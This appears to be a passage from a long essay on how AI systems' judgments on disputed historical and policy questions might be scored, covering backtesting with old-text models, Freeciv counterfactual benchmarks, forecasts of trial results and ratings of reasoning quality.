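Assael and colleagues anticipate the objection that Ithaca learned from texts that scholars had already restored and dated. They answer that it offers suggestions for scholars to consider, and that its reasoning is no more circular than any scholar's. This is a fair defence of Ithaca as a research assistant, but it doesn't make Ithaca's suggestions independent evidence. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland take a stricter view, arguing that when Ithaca suggests an alternative restoration for a text it trained on, earlier scholars' restorations have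 influenced the suggestion. For Greek literature, they therefore released ten versions of Stoicheia, so that for any passage, at least one version was not trained on it. Even that version may have been trained on a commentary or a paraphrase of the passage.

### When did Augustus write his achievements?

The emperor Augustus wrote an account of his achievements, the *Res Gestae*. Near the end he gives his age, which dates those words to AD 13 or 14, shortly before his death. Some scholars think he drafted most of the text more than a decade earlier.

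Aeneas's probability distribution for the text's date has a small peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20. Google DeepMind presents this as a quantitative way to engage with the debate. Alison Cooley, an ancient historian who co-wrote the study and examined the results, describes it more modestly in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity*, saying that Aeneas had "hedged its bets" and "exactly reflected the current difference in scholars' opinions".

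If that's all Aeneas did, it added nothing to the dispute. Cooley does report that it detected features of spelling, vocabulary and political language, and estimated the date from other texts that shared them. An epigrapher (a scholar of inscriptions) would argue in much the same way. But scholars dated those other texts, and some may have used the *Res Gestae* to do so.

The larger peak favours the later date. But if Augustus wrote a draft around 2 BC and revised it in AD 13, both peaks are right, and "When did he write it?" has two answers. Two peaks for the whole text could mean either that the system detected two stages of writing or that it was unsure about a single stage. Separate estimates for each chapter would be more useful. If the system consistently dated the chapters that scholars attribute to the draft earlier than the rest, that would be evidence for a draft.

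### Disputes that later evidence settled

When the Soviet archives opened around 1990, historians had been arguing for decades about the scale of Stalin's terror. In *The Great Terror* (1968), Robert Conquest estimated about a million executions in 1937–38 and about eight million people in labour camps at the end of 1938. In 1979 the political scientist Jerry Hough thought deaths in the purge were probably in the low hundreds of thousands. The economic historian Stephen Wheatcroft argued in 1981 that the camps could have held at most four to five million people in 1939.

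The police files recorded 681,692 executions for 1937–38, and about 1.7 million people in camps and labour colonies at the start of 1939. Conquest's estimate of executions was too high by a factor of about 1.5, while an estimate of 200,000 would have been too low by a factor of 3.4. His estimate for the camps was too high by a factor of nearly five, while the recorded number was within Wheatcroft's upper limit. Conquest was therefore more accurate on executions but less accurate on the camps, so who was more accurate about "the scale of the terror" depends on how much weight each number is given.

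The police files are also an imperfect answer key. For example, they leave out people who died under interrogation without being sentenced. Such flaws matter little when one estimate is nearly five times the recorded figure, but they could change which of two historians appears more accurate when both are within 10% of it.

Ancient DNA settled part of another long dispute. From the 1950s the archaeologist Marija Gimbutas argued that herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea had migrated into Europe and brought the Indo-European languages, the family that includes most European languages today. Colin Renfrew argued in 1987 that farmers from what is now Turkey had brought these languages thousands of years earlier. In 2015 geneticists reported that people who lived in Germany around 2500 BC got about three-quarters of their ancestry from steppe herders.

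Gimbutas correctly predicted a large migration. An archaeologist who had given it a 70% chance would have a Brier score of 0.09, and one who had given it 20% would have a worse score of 0.64. The evidence about language is indirect, because bones don't show what people spoke, although Renfrew himself later accepted that the DNA had vindicated her theory. Gimbutas also believed that the herders were warriors who overthrew a peaceful society centred on women, but their ancestry doesn't show whether she was right.

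These examples suggest that testers could score a system by breaking each dispute into claims they can check against the new evidence, getting a number or a probability from the system for each claim, and comparing its scores with the historians' scores. The system must have had no access to what the archives or the DNA revealed, but a modern language model has been trained on text about both.

### Models that read only old texts

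Backtesting means testing a forecaster on past questions while withholding everything learned after a chosen date. Telling a language model to ignore what happened later isn't enough, because that knowledge may still shape its answers. Researchers call this problem lookahead bias. One remedy is to train a new model only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained this way, describes a separate family called ChronoGPT, which has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could test a version from around 2010 on the steppe migration.

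It's hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data, though. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Their scans of old books contained library stamps, web addresses and notes by modern editors, which they tried to remove. They report that an earlier model with a cutoff of 1930 could name the US president of 1936. Training a model to answer questions can introduce more later knowledge, since developers usually use example answers written by modern people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues took their answers from old documents instead.

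Liu (2026) had more trouble with classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840* because the digital collections don't give publication dates. He first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained twentieth-century writing but very little from the two centuries before 1840, the intended cutoff. Liu then rebuilt it with 12,262 books. A check for signs of modern text that his cleaning rules didn't cover still found at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

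Liu looked for the cutoff in the model itself by measuring, year by year, how well it predicted the text of official histories compared with a modern model. If it had learned nothing from after 1840, its predictions should get worse from then on. They got worse gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles that made up most of the model's recent training material ended in 1820. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late material he already knew was in the collection. A model can therefore pass a cutoff test even if its training text included the answer to a particular dispute.

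Old-text models are also weak. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model scored 43.3%, while a modern model with just over half as many parameters scored 77.4%. Some of those questions need modern knowledge, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. If an old-text model did worse than the historians of its time, the cause could be poor reasoning rather than a lack of evidence. If it did better, that wouldn't show that the much larger system people consult is accurate for the same reasons.

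### Has later research answered the question?

Backtesting also needs a judge to decide what the later evidence shows. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) backtested several question generators in astronomy, some of which used language models. The generators proposed research questions based on papers published by the end of 2020. Mao froze the questions, retrieved the most relevant papers from 2021 onwards, and had a judge decide whether those papers answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or did not address it. The judge also decided whether the papers supported or refuted the assumption behind the question.

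One early success concerned the planet HD 209458b. Some research had suggested that its atmosphere contained surprisingly little water. One of the frozen questions challenged this result, and three later analyses refuted it.

In a larger trial, later papers engaged with 96% of the questions a language model produced on its own and 73% of questions from random templates. But they answered only 15% of the language model's questions, compared with 39% of those from a method that started from the structure of the earlier evidence. Mao concludes that the language model's questions reflected memory of which topics would attract attention but no specific foresight about which questions researchers would answer.

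Mao then asked two people and five AI models to judge the same 90 items independently. He measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two people scored 0.17. If chance would make them agree on 40% of the items, they agreed on about 50%. The most advanced AI models scored 0.60 with one another, or 76% agreement on the same assumption, but none of the five models scored above 0.26 with the professional human annotator. The models may have interpreted the categories in a consistent way that people didn't share.

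Disagreement between judges undermines the percentages more than the comparisons. Mao found that the ranking of the question generators stayed the same under three different judges, but a figure such as "later research answered 39% of these questions" depends heavily on who is judging. Two historians could similarly read the same newly opened archive and disagree about whether it had settled anything. Testers can reduce this disagreement by agreeing beforehand on what would count as an answer. "How many executions did the police record in 1937 and 1938?" requires much less judgment than "Has research since 1990 explained the terror?"

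### Why settled disputes may be a poor sample

A system that did well on every settled dispute might still do badly on the rest. Disputes tend to be settled when they depend on something physical or countable that survived. Suppose new evidence settles 10% of disputes, and a system is right on 80% of those but on only half of the others. A backtest on the settled disputes would show 80% accuracy, but the system's accuracy over all disputes would be 53% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5).

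*Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example of this. It covers 1,184 medieval legal documents from Bologna, which no existing model could have read because they had never been public. Specialists had filled 3,133 of the gaps from context, with a median length of 6 characters. For another 2,694 gaps, with a median length of 9 characters, they could estimate the length but couldn't recover the text. They were most confident about short gaps and standard legal wording. A system's score on the gaps that specialists can fill would probably exaggerate its accuracy on the ones they can't.

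Testers can also distort the sample by choosing famous cases. A dispute often becomes famous because the accepted view turned out to be wrong, as the sigma rule did. A system that always sided with the minority would seem very accurate on a list of such cases but do badly on one that also included disputes in which new evidence confirmed the majority view.

A better test would start with disputes that are still open. Testers could record the system's and the historians' answers now, score them as evidence arrives, and count the questions that stay open. In a similar test in astronomy, Mao froze 200 questions in August 2026 and plans to score them against research published from 2027 to 2030. For recent history, testers could use government files that are released after a fixed number of years. This would reduce the bias because the release date doesn't depend on how easily the files settle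 a dispute, but it can't help with questions that no files cover.

### Explanation and significance

Even if a system had predicted every figure in the Soviet police files, historians would still disagree about why the terror happened. Some emphasise Stalin's plans, and others emphasise the role of local officials and rivalries within the party. The archives contained orders setting execution quotas for each region, which supports the view that Moscow planned the killing, but also requests from local officials for higher quotas. A system could have predicted both kinds of document and still explained poorly how they fit together.

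Accuracy scores also don't reflect how much each fact matters. In the Ithaca test, an error of twenty years counts the same for a shopkeeper's tombstone as for the Kleinias decree. The decree's date matters more to history because it determines whether Athens tightened its collection of tribute from its empire in the 420s, during its long war with Sparta, or a generation earlier. Testers could give more weight to the most important inscriptions, but they would have to rely on historians to identify them, and historians disagree about which ones matter most.

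## Can claims about causes and policy effects be scored?

Claims about what a policy did are hard to score because we only see one course of events. If a state raises its minimum wage, we can count the jobs there a year later, but we can't count the jobs the state would have had without the raise. The effect of the raise is the difference between those two numbers. Some economists expect employers to hire fewer people when labour costs more. Others argue that many employers have enough power over wages to absorb a raise without cutting jobs. Both sides have decades of employment figures, but those figures don't include how many jobs there would have been under a different policy.

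Stating a claim about causes or policy effects as a probability helps, as it does with the chance of war in 1914. For example, the claim could be that a raise lowered the chance of job growth by 10 percentage points.

*Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes forecasts of five American indicators, including Covid deaths, GDP and the stock market. People forecast each indicator twice, once assuming Trump would win the 2020 election and once assuming he would lose. When the 2022 figures arrived, two of the five forecasts for a defeat had beaten chance. Because Trump lost, nobody can ever score the forecasts for a victory, or the predicted difference between a victory and a defeat, which is what a voter would have wanted to know.

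### Conditional and causal forecasts

Those election questions required conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if we observe some event. A causal forecast gives the probability of the outcome if someone intervenes to bring the event about. Observing an event can raise the probability of an outcome even when bringing the event about would lower it.

Imagine 100 states, half of them booming and half slumping. Booming states are more likely to raise the minimum wage, and in both kinds of state a raise cuts the chance of job growth by 10 points:

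| Economy | States | Share that raise the wage | Chance of job growth with a raise | Chance without a raise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booming | 50 | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Slumping | 50 | 20% | 30% | 40% |

In a hypothetical set of 100 states, 40 booming states and 10 slumping ones raise the minimum wage. On average, jobs grow in 28 of these booming states and 3 of the slumping ones, or 62% of the states that raise it. The other 10 booming states and 40 slumping ones leave the wage alone, and jobs grow in 8 and 16 of them, or 48%. Growth is therefore 14 points more common in states that raise the wage, even though a raise lowers the chance of growth by 10 points in both booming and slumping states. If all 100 states raised the wage, jobs would grow in 50 of them on average, and if none did, in 60.

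On the question "if this state raises its minimum wage, will jobs grow?", a forecaster who says 62% has an expected Brier score of 0.236. One who gives the causal answer, 50%, scores 0.25, which is worse. So a forecaster could have the best possible record on such questions and still be wrong about whether raising the minimum wage helps or hurts job growth.

The obvious fix is to make separate forecasts for booming and slumping states. The forecasts are then 70% against 80% in booming states and 30% against 40% in slumping ones, which makes the harm visible. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see causal forecasts as combinations of conditional ones like these. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too much work for people, but someone using an AI system could get all the forecasts at a higher cost. At least one company already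 sells something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

Holding a list of factors fixed isolates the effect of raising the minimum wage only if the list includes everything that affects both the decision to raise it and job growth, and economists disagree about what belongs on that list. Adding factors can also make the estimate worse. If shops respond to a raise by closing earlier, a forecaster who holds their opening hours fixed leaves out part of the harm she was trying to measure.

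AI systems may not even be good at the conditional questions. The same post reports the institute's finding that earlier systems did worse on them. It gives no figures, but says the systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They believe current systems are still worse than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how the systems compare with an average smart person. They hope to have a proper measurement within a few months. Until then, there is no good basis for calling any system superhuman at conditional forecasts, let alone causal ones.

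### Estimating what would have happened

Researchers can statistically estimate what would have happened without a policy change and score people's answers against that estimate. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. For each of five policy changes, the researchers fitted a regression to data from before the change to estimate how much activity there would have been without it. They marked the outcome "stable" if real activity stayed within 20% of the estimate, and "increase" or "decrease" otherwise. Several language models and twelve people who knew the system then answered the same 40 questions from the same materials.

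This is a fair way to compare forecasters if the regression is good. But the answer key is a model's estimate, so it can penalise a better forecaster, as a key made by vote can. The researchers also chose the 20% cutoff after seeing how it would divide the answers. And 40 questions about five policies amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

If this method were applied to the minimum wage, economists would dispute the answer key. To estimate what would have happened in a state without an increase, they look at other states that didn't raise the wage, and they disagree about which states make a fair comparison. Whoever picks the comparison states would largely decide which economists score well.

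### Worlds that can be rerun

In a computer simulation, a researcher can find the missing number without estimating it, by saving the simulation, changing one thing and running it again. US intelligence agencies became interested in this because analysts who review a failure usually claim that some other method would have worked. IARPA, which funds research for those agencies, set up a programme to test such claims. Its description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that little research had measured their accuracy. Tetlock had pointed to the same gap in a 2015 master class, saying that forecasting tournaments were "at least two-thirds short" of a method for guiding policy with precision (transcript in Edge, 2015).

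Nobody can rerun history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock, Mellers and some of the superforecasters competed.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports results from one part of FOCUS. Teams of three trained on one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and a model of city traffic. Each team then spent 12 hours over six days on 18 "what if" questions. The researchers compared ways of combining the three members' answers. Including each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones reduced the error most. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about the factual outcomes made the answers slightly worse, by 0.0019.

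That last result gives no sign that a good record on facts carries over to judgments about what would have happened. All the differences were below 0.01, though, so any benefit was probably too small for this study to detect.

### Changing one thing in a strategy game

Newer tests use Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) let computer players play to turn 60, then wrote a report on the state of the game world. Forecasters read the report and predicted what would happen at seven later points, up to turn 270. For causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, made one change, either turning a civilisation into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the copy run on. A civilisation's prosperity didn't affect whether it got the gold, so the problem with the booming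 states doesn't arise.

For each of nine models, forecasts made with knowledge of the change were closer to the outcome than those made without it, but only by an average of 0.013 to 0.062. Lee and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine. Its Brier score was 0.169 without any "if" in the question and 0.165 with an "if" that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. They take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". They're probably right, but this doesn't show that the model can predict the effect of the change.

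Most of the benchmark consists of ordinary forecasts. Across 30 models, scores on its 4,655 yes/no questions correlated at 0.43 with scores on real-world questions from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The correlation was 0.63 for the nearest date and 0.17 for the fifth of the seven dates. These correlations don't show that skill in the game carries over to real policy, because both sets of scores come from questions about what will happen with no intervention, and *ForecastBench* has no causal scores to compare. The game scores also correlated at 0.48 with a general index of AI capability, so the link may only mean that better models are better at most things.

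There is no usable human baseline yet. Ten members of the public answered 24 numerical questions about two of the worlds. Their pooled forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the five possible ranges. Lee and colleagues treat this trial as a check that people can take the test at all.

At present they score a forecast against a single run of the game. They plan to run the same world many times with different random numbers and see how often the event happens, which would make such tests much more sensitive. With enough reruns, one question could separate a forecast of 30% from one of 40%, whereas the earlier example needed about 340 questions to do so.

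### Right direction, wrong size

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same game on a larger scale, with 475 worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as destroying cities, revealing maps and making civilisations more aggressive. From each saved game they ran one copy unchanged, one with the real change and one with a placebo. For example, where the real change raised aggression by 90 points, the placebo raised it by 3.

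They scored predictions of the size of an effect as

1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. Suppose two changes cause a civilisation to lose 4 cities and 2 cities, and a model predicts losses of 10 and 1. The errors total 7 and the true losses total 6, so the score is 1 − 7/6, or about −0.17. The model predicted the right direction both times but scored lower than it would have by predicting no effect.

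The table shows four of the eleven models, along with one of them given extra help:

| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts (extending the trend = 0) | Direction of effect (guessing = 50%) | Size of effect (predicting none = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | 0.13 |

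(GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI.)

All eleven models scored below zero on predicting the size of effects. They changed their forecasts too much, and by about as much for the placebos as for the real changes. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at ordinary numerical forecasts but only slightly better than chance at predicting the direction of an effect. I expect the same gap between ordinary and causal forecasts in real policy until someone shows otherwise, since real policy is messier than Freeciv.

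The last row is more encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol went from −0.60 to 0.13 with tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. So a model that knew how the world worked could predict the effects, at least in part. Economists have no such manual for the labour market, and they haven't observed hundreds of other versions of it.

### When a policy breaks a trend

More capable models can do better or worse at this kind of forecast depending on how the test scores them. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for ranges instead of yes/no probabilities. They scored the ranges with a rule that in effect applies the Brier score at every possible cutoff. In the game Freeciv, more capable models gave better ranges for the nearest date (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones for the furthest date (−0.42). They still did better on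 yes/no questions about the same game (0.45).

The problem is in the highest estimates, which more capable models raise when they detect fast growth. When a war or a collapse then ends the growth, those estimates turn out to be far too high. Merrill and colleagues reproduced this with artificial epidemics in which a public-health measure stops exponential spread. When the growth was linear before the crash, the more capable models did better, as usual.

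They also found it in real data on Covid, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast late-1980s Brazilian prices, its response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them. Its forecasts still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

A forecaster who keeps extending an exponential trend will misjudge the policies that end it, such as currency reforms and public-health measures, and those are the policies that matter most. This failure is less of a worry when forecasting how a minimum wage affects employment, because employment seldom grows exponentially.

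These games could show whether a system can tell states that raise the minimum wage from states made to raise it, and a system that fails at this in Freeciv shouldn't get much credit for its views on wages. Passing wouldn't show that the system is right about employers, because a simulation of the labour market would need rules for how they respond to a higher minimum wage. If its designers assumed that employers hire fewer people when labour costs more, raising the minimum wage would destroy jobs in the simulation. If they assumed that employers have power over wages, it might not. The designers would have settled the dispute themselves before anyone made a forecast. Li and colleagues say that results on their benchmark don't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

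### Forecasting the results of trials

A forecast of a randomised trial's result is a causal forecast that will be scored against real people's outcomes instead of simulated ones. If the 100 states tossed coins to decide whether to raise the wage, equal shares of booming and slumping states would raise it, on average. Growth would then follow 50% of raises and 60% of non-raises, and the conditional forecast would match the causal one.

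Experts as a group are decent at predicting the effects of interventions. In a 2018 study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, 208 academics predicted how hard people would work at a dull typing task under different payments and messages. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and citations were unrelated to accuracy. An AI system that beat 90% of these experts would still have been less accurate than their average forecast.

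In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate how such people would respond to each version of a survey, and took the difference between the simulated responses as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which the researchers say matched or beat human forecasters' predictions. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

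This is the closest thing to superhuman accuracy on causal questions so far. But a correlation only measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, so it would be the same if every prediction were three times too large. The size of a policy's effect usually matters a great deal. Most voters would consider a raise that eliminates a thousand jobs a different policy from one that eliminates a hundred thousand.

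Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, scored forecasts of effect sizes too. She had AI models turn the preregistered plans of economic studies into forecasting questions, and used only results that became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people.

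On the 862 questions recent enough for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the published result. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Even a perfect forecaster would miss the published figures slightly, because a trial estimates the true effect from a limited number of people. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting no effect. The models' stated ranges contained the result about as often as they should.

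Language models beat the "no effect" guess on real trials but did worse than it in Freeciv. One likely reason is that their training data includes many economic trials of cash grants, tutoring and job training, but hardly any experiments on edited Freeciv games. If that's right, we should trust the models most on policies that resemble ones already tested. But forecasts add least for those policies, which is close to Vivalt's worry about what research gains by confirming results that a model can predict.

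Vivalt's benchmarks are simple rules, and no economists forecasted the same questions, so her comparison can't show that Astra is better than experts. Her models also produced 14,103 questions from the study plans, but most had no matching number in the finished papers. Nobody knows how well the models would have done on outcomes that researchers planned to measure but didn't report.

### From a trial to a national law

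Almost none of this evidence concerns policies like a minimum wage. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 involved randomisation. The other two, on school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with US food assistance, compared the change in places that adopted the policy with the change in places that didn't. Much of the research on minimum wages uses this method. A system that predicts the published result of such a study has predicted the method's estimate, including any error from a poor choice of comparison places.

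A trial of higher pay could misjudge the effect of a national law on jobs. Suppose economists pick 10 of a town's 100 cafés at random and have them raise wages. Those cafés raise their prices, lose customers to the other 90 and lay off staff. Under a national law, all 100 would raise prices together, so customers would have less reason to switch and fewer staff might lose their jobs. The trial could also underestimate job losses. Nobody will develop a cheap ordering machine for ten cafés, but a national law might make it profitable to do so a few years later.

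A system could forecast the café trial perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of a minimum wage law, and its record on the trial would not show the error. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage could likewise agree about the trial and disagree only about what happens when every employer has to pay more.

Randomising the law itself would remove that step, but the United States has only 50 states. If growth occurred in 50% of states with a raise and 60% of states without one, each group would need about 200 states for the gap to reach twice its standard error. There are more counties than states, but workers commute between counties and customers cross county lines for cheaper coffee, which brings back the problem with the cafés.

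### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Another way to score people on causal claims is to have them predict which published findings will hold up when a new team repeats the study. This is attractive because policy disputes are often about which studies to believe. Vivalt cites two well-known projects of this kind, along with other work on human forecasts, as evidence that people can predict results to some extent but make systematic errors.

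In one of them, published in 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues had researchers trade on whether 41 psychology findings would replicate. The market prices favored the correct outcome for 29 of them, or 71%. Only 16 of the findings replicated, so someone who bet against every one would have been right 25 times, or 61%. The traders had some idea which findings would replicate, but they trusted published work too much.

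An AI system that beat such a market would have shown skill at spotting weak evidence. We could reasonably give its opinion some weight when two minimum-wage studies conflict and one of them rests on a small sample or a method that looks chosen to produce the result.

The skill is less useful when both studies are sound and the economists disagree about what they mean. In the most famous minimum-wage study, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, and found no job losses. Nobody can repeat that raise, but other economists can reanalyse the data or study a later raise somewhere else. Reanalysis may not settle the question, because researchers given the same data in many-analyst studies have reached different conclusions. If a later raise reduces employment, the first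 finding may have been wrong, or the effect may vary by place and decade.

A finding can also replicate perfectly and still mislead people about cause and effect. In the 100 imaginary states, growth is 14 points more common after a raise because booming states raise the wage more often. Other teams with fresh samples of states would find about the same gap. A forecaster who gave 95% to "this finding will replicate" would deserve full credit, but anyone who took her score as support for raising the wage would repeat the first team's mistake.

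## Can the quality of reasoning stand in for an answer key?

A reader can often see that an argument is bad even when she has no other way to check its conclusion. In the 100 imaginary states, for example, anyone who noticed that booming states raised the wage more often could have spotted the first team's mistake without knowing how a minimum wage affects jobs.

Suppose an AI system argues that a higher minimum wage destroyed 20,000 jobs in one state. Nobody can count the jobs that would otherwise have existed, but a reader can check whether the studies the system cites report what it claims. She can also redo the arithmetic, ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and search for studies the system left out. These tests go further than consistency checks, which only compare a system's answers with one another. If three of the ten studies it cites don't exist, she should trust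 the argument less, whatever the true effect on jobs was.

### Why good reasoning needs a track record

An argument's conclusion may be true or false whether or not anyone finds a fault in the reasoning. In Miao and colleagues' study, AI agents with opposing starting beliefs wrote reports on immigration, and expert reviewers passed reports from both sides.

To choose between two arguments with no visible faults, a reader needs positive signs of good reasoning, such as citing precedents, considering contrary evidence or admitting doubt. She also needs a reason to think that arguments with these signs are correct more often, because otherwise "careful reasoning" might only be a style that educated people enjoy reading. Somebody has to test this by collecting arguments about questions with known answers and checking which signs go with correct conclusions, so judging arguments by their reasoning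 still depends on having answer keys for some questions.

Signs of good reasoning may still be useful on disputed questions, even if they have only been tested on settled ones. If a thermometer gives the right readings in melting ice and boiling water, we can trust it at 40°C without another test, though we should be more careful at 900°C. It's hard to tell how far disputed questions lie outside the tested range. Disputes among experts are a particular worry because if the experts on both sides cite precedents and weigh the evidence against their own view, we can't use these signs to choose between them, however well the signs separate experts from cranks.

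### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and reputation, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind because she doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman answered that she can have her own reasons for thinking that one expert has better reasons than another.

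The arguments themselves rarely provide such reasons directly. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice also can't judge how strongly they support the conclusion, but can watch how the experts argue. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence her opponent presents, and the opponent never rebuts hers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and thinks it is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are good. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

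Out-arguing an opponent is much weaker evidence of being right when one side is a language model. When a historian stops offering rebuttals, she has probably run out of good ones. A model can write a plausible-looking rebuttal to almost anything within seconds, and researchers routinely have models defend false claims. A model would therefore out-argue most historians whether or not it was right.

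Goldman is also wary of counting experts. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and the novice then learns that Y believes it too. Her odds that the claim is true should change by a factor of

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If Y is a disciple who copies X 90% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. If Y examines X's reasons and agrees 90% of the time when X is right but 45% when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles those odds. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he objects that Goldman's principle about opinions that aren't independent is false in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A disciple who chose her teacher well may be an exception to the principle, because her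 choice is evidence that X is reliable even if she now copies everything X says.

Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is a good reason to discount a company-funded study, but it doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias.

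Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. For example, most people in 2001 couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore confirm that an astronomer was right without learning astronomy. But this works only when the answer eventually becomes obvious to outsiders, and on a disputed question it hasn't. The novice's best evidence is then the expert's record on other questions, and the novice again has to judge how far that record applies to the disputed one.

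Some philosophers think this approach is too demanding for novices. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that a novice has little hope of settling the issue herself, because training gives the experts a large advantage. But it doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably move her from uncertainty to a better-justified view. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed.

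### Do better explanations come with better forecasts?

Forecasting tournaments let researchers test signs of good reasoning, because many forecasters write down their reasons and the outcomes later become known. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score such explanations. In one example, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens.

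The two best signs of accuracy were using comparison classes and showing dialectical complexity. Dialectical complexity roughly means taking opposing views seriously ("however") instead of adding more reasons for one view ("moreover"). Among 485 paid online workers, the correlations with accuracy were 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. In an earlier tournament, with 1,948 yearly records, they were 0.32 and 0.28. Karvetski and colleagues call these effects small to medium.

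Language models can now look for many more signs. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, listed 60 patterns of reasoning, including gut feeling, extreme confidence, use of statistics and attention to the reliability of sources. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 55,463 explanations for each pattern and combined the scores into one rating. The table shows how closely different ratings tracked accuracy:

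| Who or what rated the explanations | Correlation for single forecasts | Correlation for forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, 60 patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, on a sample that people also rated | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| People, on the same sample | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, on a separate forecasting study | 0.16 | 0.46 |

(The forecaster column averages each person's explanations and scores over many questions.)

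These correlations are easier to picture as a choice between two forecasts. If ratings and accuracy both follow bell curves, the forecast with the better-rated explanation is the more accurate one with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

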